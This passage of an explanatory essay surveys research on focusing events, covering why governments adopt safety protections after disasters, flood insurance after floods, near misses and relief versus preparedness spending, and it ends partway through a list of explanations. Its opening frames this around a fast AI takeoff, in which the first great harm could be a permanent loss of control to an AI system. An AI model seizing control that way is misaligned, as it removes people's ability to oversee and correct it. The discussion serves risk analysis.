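# Focusing events: why protection usually follows disasters, and what that means for a fast AI takeoff

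## What a focusing event is and how it changes policy

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. Earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters, later gave it a narrower meaning that many researchers have adopted. They use it to explain why governments often adopt safety protections only after people have died, though experts had recommended them for years.

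*The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) describes an early case, California's rules for school buildings. After an earthquake damaged Santa Barbara in 1925, some people there recognised that building codes should address shaking, but local boosters denied the danger. In 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach wrecked a school. The state passed the Field Act that same year, requiring better school buildings at least eight years after the idea of building for earthquakes had emerged.

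A society that protects itself in this way has to suffer a first disaster and come through it able to use what it learned. Some people who study artificial intelligence doubt that this would hold for AI. They worry about a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months rather than years or decades. The first great harm might then be a decisive event, one after which those harmed can correct nothing, such as a permanent loss of control to an AI system. People would have to act before such a disaster, on whatever warnings or near misses they had. A warning is a forecast, report or indicator of a danger that has not yet done the harm in question, and a near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, by luck or by design. People would need to make defensive investments, meaning money, rules or work that lowers the chance or the damage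 of a future disaster (also called hardening or prevention). Relief, the money that governments spend after a disaster to compensate victims and rebuild, lowers neither the chance nor the damage of the next one.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon based his account on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy in the United States. He borrowed from the garbage can model, a theory of organisations, and dropped the assumption that a government notices a problem, looks for solutions and picks the best one. Instead, he described three streams of activity that run side by side, largely independently. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the problem stream as the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream consists of ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government have developed,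 whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream covers the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood.

Policy can change when the three meet. The process begins when people start to see a condition as a problem. This may happen because an indicator, such as the crime rate or the number of disease cases, gets worse, or because officials hear that an existing programme is failing. Kingdon thought that indicators often get too little notice on their own and need "a little push", which a disaster can supply. An advocate who already has a proposal then argues that it would have prevented or reduced the harm. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs because they invest time, energy and resources in getting a proposal adopted. A policy window is the short period when a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide.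 Legislators may act during it. If they do not, attention moves elsewhere and the advocate waits for another chance.

So the solution often exists before the problem it ends up attached to, which partly explains how quickly laws can follow a disaster. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that many provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had been on its supporters' wish list for years before 11 September 2001. The same pattern also explains why a recommendation that everyone in a field knows can go unadopted. The recommendation may be sound but lack a problem that enough people outside the field find urgent.

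Kingdon thought that a disaster needs what he called an accompaniment to change policy, such as an existing idea that it can reinforce or another event close to it in time. People may dismiss a single crash as a fluke until a second one suggests a trend. In his interviews, all the mentions of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the next year.

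The framework has become one of the most popular in policy studies. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 English-language journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also report the long-standing complaint that its users define the same terms differently. "Focusing event" is one example. Kingdon used it for a disaster, for a symbol that suddenly catches on (such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for rising medical costs in the 1970s) and for a policymaker's personal experience. These work differently, and only a disaster happens at a definite time and place.

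### Birkland's definition

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) narrowed the concept of a focusing event to disasters. He set out several criteria, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes and applies.

A focusing event must be sudden, unlike a danger that people come to know through indicators, such as a strain of influenza that spreads over many months. It must also be relatively rare, and Birkland has since suggested that events which become frequent may stop working as focusing events. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, so in principle an event that does little damage can qualify if it shows that much worse could happen. The actual or possible harm must fall on a definable place or community of interest. Flying is safer than driving, but air crashes change policy more readily than road accidents because one crash kills many people at once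 in one place, while road deaths are spread across the country and the year.

The last criterion is that policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Officials and companies that hear of a failure early can prepare an account of it. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005), a student's summary of Birkland's work, lists the loss of that head start as one reason why sudden events shift power towards groups that want change. Other reasons are that more attention to a policy tends to mean more criticism of it, and that advocacy groups mobilise their supporters. COVID-19 is a doubtful case on these criteria because it was a global danger and officials knew of it before the public did.

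Birkland called events that meet the criteria *potential* focusing events. Anyone can check the criteria within days of a disaster, but nobody can tell how much attention an event will command until its effects have played out. Birkland looked for those effects over the following two years. If researchers used the name "focusing events" only for events that had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Adding "potential" leaves open whether a given event will change the agenda, and Birkland found that this varies a great deal from one kind of disaster to another.

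### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that most Americans considered pristine wilderness. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on legislation about cleaning up oil spills, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act. DeLeo and colleagues credit the Act with substantial changes to how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

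Television contributed much to the spill's influence. Broadcasters could show the rest of the country oiled birds, sea mammals and beaches in real time, and Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence twenty years earlier, when such pictures were harder to spread. The setting also mattered. He suggests that a spill in an already industrial harbour might have seemed like one more in a long series of harms to the environment.

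Industry and environmental groups then competed to define what the spill meant. According to Birkland's lecture, Exxon variously blamed an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. After the spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and mentioned particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the Exxon Valdez. Both strategies were sensible, since wider interest helped those who wanted a law, while their opponents were better off if the issue stayed small and technical.

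The case fits Kingdon's account closely. Congress probably learned nothing new from the grounding about whether tankers could leak. More plausibly, the grounding made it politically riskier to block a bill. After fourteen years of deadlock, Congress passed a statute within about a year and a half, which is about as clear a sequence as this field offers. Congress might have passed a similar law in the 1990s anyway, and there is no way to know.

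### Why similar harm moves some policy communities and not others

Birkland's book compared oil spills with nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and some of its fuel melted. Many people consider this the most serious accident at any American nuclear power plant, but its policy results were less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

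Birkland gives two reasons. First, the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, which left its meaning open to interpretation. The nuclear industry readily went to Congress to argue that layers of backup systems had done their job and that the accident was in effect a success. Second, the politics of nuclear power had already hardened. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists whose work Birkland draws on, found that the closed circle of officials and legislators who had promoted nuclear power had fallen apart by 1974, and that civilian nuclear power was by then practically dead as an option. On this evidence, the American nuclear industry was already in decline before Three Mile Island, the accident many people believe killed it.

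Earthquakes and hurricanes are a cleaner comparison, since nobody causes either and both can destroy a city. California has repeatedly changed its laws after earthquakes. The table lists some of the laws that Birkland matches to the events that prompted them.

| Earthquake | Laws and programmes that followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings (1933); Riley Act (1933) |
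| San Fernando, 1971 | Alquist-Priolo Act on zoning near faults (1972); Hospital Safety Act (1973); Seismic Safety Commission Act (1975) |
| Coalinga, 1983 | Unreinforced Masonry Building Law (1986) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Essential Services Building Seismic Safety Act (1986) |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bond act to rehabilitate public buildings (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital retrofit and replacement programme (1994) |

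Every law in the table came within four years of its earthquake, and one followed an earthquake in another country. Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. In 1977 Congress set up a programme to reduce earthquake hazards, but it did nothing similar for wind until 2004.

Birkland attributes much of the difference to the people who work on each hazard between disasters. Earthquakes had a large professional community of seismologists and engineers, some of it dating from 1906, when scientists founded the Seismological Society of America after the San Francisco earthquake. It also had influential supporters, including Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. The hurricane community was small. Birkland calls disaster policy of this kind "policy without publics" because no mass movement demands stronger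 walls, so progress depends on technical experts who already know what they want. Testimony in congressional hearings supports his explanation. When a hearing concerned a particular earthquake or hurricane, witnesses talked most about relief. In other hearings, earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing the hazard, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief.

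Other differences point the same way. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming, so people prepare and evacuate, and they may learn to live with storms, but nobody can predict an earthquake, which adds to the dread. Large earthquakes had struck California repeatedly, while hurricane damage was spread across many states. Engineers can do much to make buildings safer in an earthquake, whereas protection from hurricanes relies on limiting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

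The two hazards differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. But Hurricane Andrew suggests that a large enough disaster can make up for a weak community of experts. It revealed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of building codes and insurers' exposure to catastrophic losses. Florida revised the South Florida Building Code and its enforcement, created a catastrophe fund and, in 1999, started a $10 million-a-year programme to reduce hurricane losses.

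### How long attention lasts

Advocates hurry after a disaster because they expect the public to lose interest. In the best-known account of this decline, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that most major domestic problems in the United States pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the first stage, the problem may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, often because of dramatic events, the public discovers the problem and becomes both frightened and confident that something effective can be done soon. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and the rest get bored. In the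 fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long time, though interest occasionally returns.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting in themselves for long. He also thought that the agencies and programmes governments create during the burst of enthusiasm almost always survive it, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more effort afterwards than one that has not.

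*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this against a record of 2,071 events in which the US government created, replaced or abolished federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in bursts. For example, two thirds of the changes in environmental policy fell in the 1970s and early 1980s. In five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs, with some reservations. The test was inconclusive for areas that peaked at the beginning or end of the period, and activity in housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was not clearly higher after the peak than before. Reorganising an agency is also only an indirect sign of effort, and weak evidence of whether anyone is safer.

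Baumgartner and Jones describe a similar unevenness over longer periods. Their punctuated equilibrium theory holds that most policies barely change for a long time and then change abruptly. In the quiet periods, a small group of insiders dominates a policy area while few others pay attention. When attention rises, most of it is critical, the accepted view of the policy becomes negative, and the insiders lose control. A focusing event can start this process, but so can other things, as the early collapse of the insider group in nuclear power shows.

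### Attention, legislation and learning

A disaster that gets attention may lead to a new law, but DeLeo and colleagues argue that the law is not evidence of learning. Many such laws simply give existing programmes more money, without any assessment of how well those programmes work. DeLeo and colleagues follow the political scientist Peter May in distinguishing instrumental learning, which concerns whether a policy's tools work, from social learning, which concerns what the problem is and what causes it. After an oil spill, instrumental learning might mean finding out which tanker regulations keep oil out of the sea, while social learning would extend to whether anyone should be shipping oil from Alaska at all.

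A law may also reflect the powers of the body that passes it more than the causes of the disaster. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the press and Congress offered a wide range of explanations for the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, including easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress responded with harsher criminal penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few measures it could take constitutionally and politically.

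Even a law based on a sound lesson protects nobody until someone carries it out. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that obstacles at this stage often create a gap between the policy a government adopts and the outcome it achieves. The response time that matters for safety therefore runs from the event until the protection is in place, which may be long after the law passes.

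Birkland came to think his early theory had made the process look too orderly. In that theory, roughly, an event happens, its causes become clear, policymakers learn what failed, and they fix it. In his 2019 conference paper he called this "mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". He thought his main mistake was assuming that more attention and information make the meaning of an event clearer. In a field where disasters are common, another may teach specialists little. A great disaster can also widen the debate, as the attacks of 11 September did when they revived many older proposals about aviation security. He even suggests that a perfectly clear event could make change harder, because compromise needs some vagueness and opponents who see exactly what is at stake may resist more strongly.

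In the revised account, a disaster prompts people to offer many explanations and the solutions they already favored, most of which are soon dropped because they are unconstitutional or politically hopeless. Advocates of change try to circulate as many ideas as possible while the window is open. Defenders of the existing policy need only delay until the public begins to consider the costs of change, which is Downs's third stage. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee change. DeLeo and colleagues add that, according to some research, windows tend to open through accumulated experience with the same problem rather than through single events.

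Birkland admits that scholars tend to study fields prone to disasters, and so may in effect have picked their cases by the outcome they wanted to explain. Their work gives good reasons why protection follows some disasters, but no reliable figure for how often that happens or for how much protection governments put in place without a disaster.

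## Why a warning persuades less than an event

A disaster such as the Exxon Valdez spill can change policy even when specialists learn little from it. Kingdon and Birkland explain this through politics. Psychologists and economists have instead measured how differently people treat a danger they have read about and one they have lived through. Some of the difference is error, but waiting for the event can also be the right decision, at least when the loss is moderate and protection is expensive.

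### Reading the odds and living with them

Protection usually means paying a small, certain amount to avoid a large, unlikely loss. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered choices of this kind to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. In one of their six problems, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the options when pressed. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who sampled.

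Each of these percentages rests on 25 people, but the other problems gave similar results. In all six, the students who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read about it. The average gap was 36 percentage points, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. People tend to choose as if a small probability were larger than it is when they read about it, and smaller when they learn about it from their own experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

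One reason is that the students stopped sampling early, typically after about 15 draws per problem, or around seven from each option. So few draws often miss a rare outcome. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 per cent chance of a loss, they will see two losses each on average, but about 392 of them will see one or none. In the problem about losing 32 points, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced final choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices, and the first half predicted 59 per cent.

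Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that unlucky samples might explain the whole gap, without anyone misjudging anything. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. The dispute matters less for disasters than for theories of choice, because on either account someone who has never experienced a flood may go without insurance. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, and many disasters are far rarer than that. A town with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without a flood.

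People in the experiment who had only a written description gave rare losses, if anything, too much weight, so the result doesn't show that warnings are weak in themselves. But a homeowner who receives a flood map has also seen years of dry weather, and that kind of experience seems to outweigh a warning. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to take the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results.

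After a disaster, memory raises people's estimates of the risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability" for the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone whose street flooded last spring can picture a flood more easily than someone who has only read the statistics. Kahneman pointed to research on natural disasters as some of the earliest evidence for the shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether people overreact after a disaster or underreact before it, but either would produce the same sudden change in behaviour.

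### Flood insurance before and after a flood

Flood insurance in the United States offers a test outside the laboratory, because the federal government both maps the risk and sets the premiums. Homeowners can look up their flood zone, and a flood doesn't raise their premiums. Yet *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* notes that relatively few people in flood-prone areas have bought insurance voluntarily.

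Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance take-up, the number of policies per person, around floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. The main data cover 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007, and 92 per cent of them had at least one such flood. Take-up showed no trend in the years before a flood. It rose 8 per cent in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9 per cent above its earlier level. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The rise and fall repeated when the same community flooded again, and less costly floods raised take-up as much as costlier ones. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found that a recent flood raises purchases for only a short time.

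Take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Within a television market, the rise didn't depend on a community's distance from the flood or on whether it had a history of flooding at the same times as the stricken county, though both should be relevant to a viewer's own risk. News of an actual flood apparently moved people who had long been able to consult a map. That fits Birkland's point about the pictures from Alaska, and it means that an event can have some persuasive effect on people who only see it in the news.

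Gallagher then asked whether people were learning sensibly from each flood. In the standard model of learning, a homeowner's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where S is the number of floods on record, t is the number of years on record, and α and β express what the homeowner believed at the start. Every flood adds one to S permanently, so a flood ten years ago counts as much as last year's. The longer the record, the less one more flood should change the estimate. Most American communities have decades of records, and this model predicted a smaller jump in take-up and a slower decline than actually occurred.

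A model that discounts old floods fitted better. If a past flood loses a fifth of its weight each year, after nine years it counts for about 13 per cent as much as a new one. Past dry years fade at the same rate, so a homeowner never has more than about five years' worth of evidence, and each new flood greatly raises their estimate of the risk.

We can't tell from the data whether individuals forget, because people also move house, and newcomers may know nothing of floods before their arrival. Gallagher put average yearly migration at 5.5 per cent. If everyone were equally likely to move, about two fifths of residents would be newcomers after nine years. A model in which people remember every flood since they arrived, but know of none before, could also reproduce the rise and fall in take-up. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, as the migration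 explanation implies, but counties with more migration showed no significantly different pattern. Availability also fits the results, and it doesn't require any learning.

People seem to use evidence from past events better when those events happened close together. Davis found in an earlier study that the standard model could explain how people responded to a cluster of cancer cases. Gallagher (2014) points out in a London School of Economics blog post that those cases all occurred within three years, while floods are spread over decades.

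Insurance is a private purchase, and experience may do less to change what people want from government. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. They also asked about a dam that would cut the damage from a flood by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. People who had lived through disasters were not systematically more willing to pay for preparedness, whether their experience was measured by their own reports or by local disaster records. A general willingness to wait for rewards was a better predictor. Randomly assigned information about what protection costs and how well it works also changed people's answers, including among those with more disaster experience.

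This fits poorly with any simple story in which voters suffer, learn and demand protection. It fits better with Birkland's "policy without publics", in which public opinion about prevention hardly has to change. It also suggests that a warning may persuade better if it comes with a workable remedy and an estimate of its cost.

### Near misses

People also learn from a hurricane that turns away at the last moment, but they may learn the wrong lesson. In the first of two studies in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance than people without it. In the second, people decided whether to evacuate, and the near miss still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage.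 According to Newswise, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less insurance after a near miss.

Dillon and colleagues think that people mistake luck for resilience. A house's survival is evidence that it is resilient only if the storm hit it, because a storm that went elsewhere didn't test it. In practice, luck and resilience can be hard to tell apart, and people with an interest in the answer may encourage others to credit resilience, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

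Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people remember as a disaster avoided, from a "vulnerable" one, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. Only the resilient kind makes people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people took fewer precautions after hearing of a harmless earlier near miss than after hearing of one with obvious harm or of none at all. The harmless kind made them generally more optimistic, which helped explain their choices. Dillon believes that a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the odds will not help much.

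These experiments used hypothetical storms. In 2019 a real one, Hurricane Dorian, threatened Florida as a Category 5 hurricane but did not make landfall there. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas as it approached and 255 of them again several months later. Those 255 were less worried about flooding the second time, but worry presumably falls after any hurricane season. Without a survey from before the storm, we can't tell whether they ended up less worried than they were before it.

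Earthquakes can also falsely reassure people. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents who had come through the first shock without much damage tended to conclude that later ones would be mild too. The same earthquake led California to fund safer public buildings, so an event can reassure some of the people it spared and still lead legislators to act. Tinsley writes that organisations, too, often fail to use near misses to prevent later disasters, sometimes because of poor leadership and sometimes for more basic psychological reasons.

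### Why old warnings look so clear

After a disaster, investigators nearly always find that someone had predicted it, and the warning then seems as if it should have been enough. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once we know it.

When true warnings are rare, even good analysts can be left with mostly false ones. Suppose a security agency gets 1,000 warnings of attacks in a year and two of them are true. Its analysts pick out both true warnings and dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones. About 50 false warnings still remain, so any warning on the final list has less than a 4 per cent chance of being true. An investigator who works backwards from the attack will find the two true warnings quickly and has little reason to read the other 50. To judge the agency fairly, the investigator would have to ask what it would have taken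 to act on all 52.

Acting on the warnings may still have been worthwhile, because a 4 per cent chance of a terrible attack is more than enough reason to act if doing so takes little effort or money. The false warnings explain why an agency might hesitate, but they don't show that it was right to.

False alarms may also do less harm than people fear. In 1996 officials evacuated parts of South Carolina ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and, Dillon reports, found none. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. This is evidence against the idea that every false alarm reduces public trust, but we can infer little from two storms in one season about the effect of decades of mistaken predictions.

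### When waiting for the event makes sense

Some people who wait for a disaster are biased or forgetful, but a perfectly consistent planner may wait too. Suppose nobody knows how often a certain kind of disaster happens. A common way to represent that uncertainty is a gamma distribution. Its first parameter, the shape, works like a number of past events, and its second, here called the weight, works like the number of years over which they occurred. The planner begins with a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 100 years, as if half a disaster had happened in a century. The expected rate is therefore 0.5/100, or 0.5 per cent a year.

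The expected rate is the number of events divided by the number of years. Each year that passes adds one to the years, and each disaster adds one to the events. After 20 quiet years the rate is 0.5/120, about 0.42 per cent. If a disaster strikes in year 21, it rises to 1.5/121, about 1.24 per cent. The planner buys full protection, which costs 0.8 a year, if the expected yearly loss (the rate multiplied by the damage from one disaster) is higher than that.

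| Time | Expected yearly rate | Expected yearly loss if a disaster costs 100 | Expected yearly loss if a disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| After 20 quiet years | 0.42% | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| After a disaster in year 21 | 1.24% | 1.24 | 12.4 |

When a disaster costs 100, protection is worth buying only after one has happened. The planner goes 21 years without it, suffers the loss and then buys. Going without was a good bet at the start, because protection for those years would have cost 16.8 and the expected loss was only 10.5. An investigator would still call it a blunder, because spending the 16.8 would have saved 100.

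The answer changes for larger disasters. Even after 20 quiet years, protection is worth buying if a disaster would cost more than about 192 (0.8 divided by 0.5/120). At a cost of 1,000, the planner should buy at the start and keep paying through more than 500 years without a disaster. So reacting afterwards can be sensible for moderate losses that a society can absorb and that may happen again. By the same reasoning, a society should pay early to protect against very large losses, even though their probability looks tiny and may never be confirmed.

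The example also helps to separate learning from overreaction. The estimate tripled because the planner knew so little. A planner who started with 5 events in 1,000 years would have had the same expected rate of 0.5 per cent, but the disaster would have raised it only to about 0.59 per cent, too little to justify protection at 0.8. A surprising event should therefore change people's estimates most where they have the least evidence. Petkov, of Northeastern University, found something like this in the United States, where population growth fell more after hurricanes in counties that had not had one before. Floods are different because the records are long. The first planner, having bought protection, would keep it through about 66 more quiet years, while in Gallagher's data the effect of a flood had faded after nine.

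In this example, a warning can justify buying protection just as a disaster can. After 20 quiet years, the estimated rate only has to double, from 0.42 to 0.83 per cent, for protection to be worth buying. Evidence strong enough to double the estimate would have justified buying in year 20, before any damage. The calculation also favours waiting too much in one respect, because it compares only average costs. Most people would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, so they would buy earlier than the calculation implies.

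### The option value of waiting

The planner in this example could cancel protection at any time, like a homeowner who doesn't renew an insurance policy. But nobody can recover the money spent on a sea wall if the danger turns out to be small. Waiting keeps the choice open until more is known, a benefit economists call option value.

Suppose a town can build a wall for 50. There is an even chance that its river is dangerous, in which case the wall would prevent losses of 150 over its lifetime, including 10 in the first year. Otherwise the wall would prevent nothing. Building now has an expected benefit of 75, for a gain of 25. A one-year survey would show whether the river is dangerous. If the town waits for the result and builds only if the river is dangerous, it has an even chance of spending 50 to prevent losses of 140, for an expected gain of 45. The town should therefore wait, even though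 building now passes a cost-benefit test. Waiting gives it an even chance of avoiding a wasted 50, which is worth 25, and an even chance of losing 10 in the first year, which costs 5.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss it risks exceeds the money it might save. In this case, that happens once a dangerous river would do more than 50 in damage during the year's delay. If the wall takes five years to build, a one-year delay leaves the town exposed in the sixth year, so the decision depends on how dangerous the river will be by then. If the danger is growing, the town may have to start building while the current risk still looks small.

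Waiting is also worth nothing if the year brings no information. Without the survey, the town would go unprotected for the year and learn little. If only a flood can settle the question, the town has to suffer the damage to get the answer, and it can use that answer only if it survives to build the wall.

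## Why governments spend more on relief than on prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Natural disasters caused about $16.5 billion in damage a year over the same period. The usual explanation is that voters reward politicians for relief but not for prevention. Healy and Malhotra's study of presidential elections is the best-known evidence for this, but more recent surveys suggest that most Americans would prioritize prevention.

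### Relief, preparedness and the presidential vote

Healy and Malhotra matched records of damage, federal spending and votes for the country's 3,141 counties, except those in Alaska, which doesn't report election results by county. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes.

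The researchers used fixed effects, which give each county and each election its own baseline, because some counties always favour one party and some years are bad for whichever party holds the White House. They then tested whether the president's party did better than its baseline in counties that had received unusually large amounts of money, after adjusting for the damage in each county and the party's share of the vote there in the previous election.

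Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. But relief doesn't always help. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered early news coverage of the botched emergency response.

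Federal spending fitted these incentives. Counties with more damage received more relief, but not significantly more preparedness money. Counties that had voted for the president's party also received more relief. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding firefighting grants mostly related to terrorism. Officials at FEMA, the federal emergency agency, told the researchers that the shift was partly a response to criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew that focused on failures to help victims.

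*Ranking the wrong places* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Italy. In the three years after a flood or landslide in a province, neither the number of new prevention projects there nor their funding rose. Most disasters seem to be followed by repairs and little else, unlike the earthquakes and oil spills that changed American laws.

### What a dollar of preparedness saved

This neglect matters only if preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, taking account of earlier damage and relief. They estimated that 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced damage in the current four-year cycle by 0.105 per cent. They converted this into dollars as follows:

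- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it is about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1 per cent of it is $6.7 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

A levee goes on working after the next election, so the researchers also estimated the value of all the damage that a dollar would prevent in future. They assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and that preparedness projects lose 6 per cent of their effectiveness a year. Over four years these come to about 17 and 26 per cent. The benefit in each cycle is therefore worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 68 per cent, of the benefit in the cycle before. Adding up all the future cycles gives

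7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.5

which the paper, after some rounding, reports as about $15.

Other researchers often repeat the $15 estimate, which is much less certain than it looks. Given the margin of error on the 0.105 per cent, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The 6 per cent depreciation rate is an assumption based on how fast equipment and buildings wear out in American manufacturing. If preparedness projects lost 12 per cent of their value a year instead, the $15 would fall to less than $9.

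The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If the government funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. They calculate that an extra dollar per person in 2000 would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of $4.07 billion, but this assumes that new projects would work as well as the existing ones. Even $1.60 is more than the dollar spent, so the study gives good reason to think the existing projects were worth their cost, but it provides much weaker evidence on how far to expand them.

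### Five possible explanations

Healy and Malhotra offered five reasons why voters might reward relief and not preparedness, and their data let them test some of these.

People may prefer money paid to them directly to a benefit they share with everyone else. Most relief consisted of direct payments, while preparedness money mostly went to shared projects such as flood control. When the researchers separated the two kinds of relief, direct payments to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. This is the best-supported of the five explanations, though it may not be complete. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that they received personally.

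Voters may also fail to notice preparedness, because journalists cover rescues more readily than drainage projects. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that the largest projects won votes, as they might if voters were overlooking the smaller ones. But they had no data on news coverage, and even a large project can get little publicity.

A president may struggle to claim credit for a project whose benefits appear only years later, under a successor. Voters also didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which received about 45 per cent of preparedness money. But even these projects may not face a serious flood until long after they are finished.

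Voters also can't see the damage that a levee prevented. To judge its value, they would have to imagine the same flood without it, whereas anyone can see what a relief payment is worth. Healy and Malhotra didn't test this explanation directly. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) describes a model in which prevention is risky for a politician because voters can't see what it averted. She loses the next election if a disaster strikes, but if she averts it, voters may decide that her precautions were unnecessary and wasteful.

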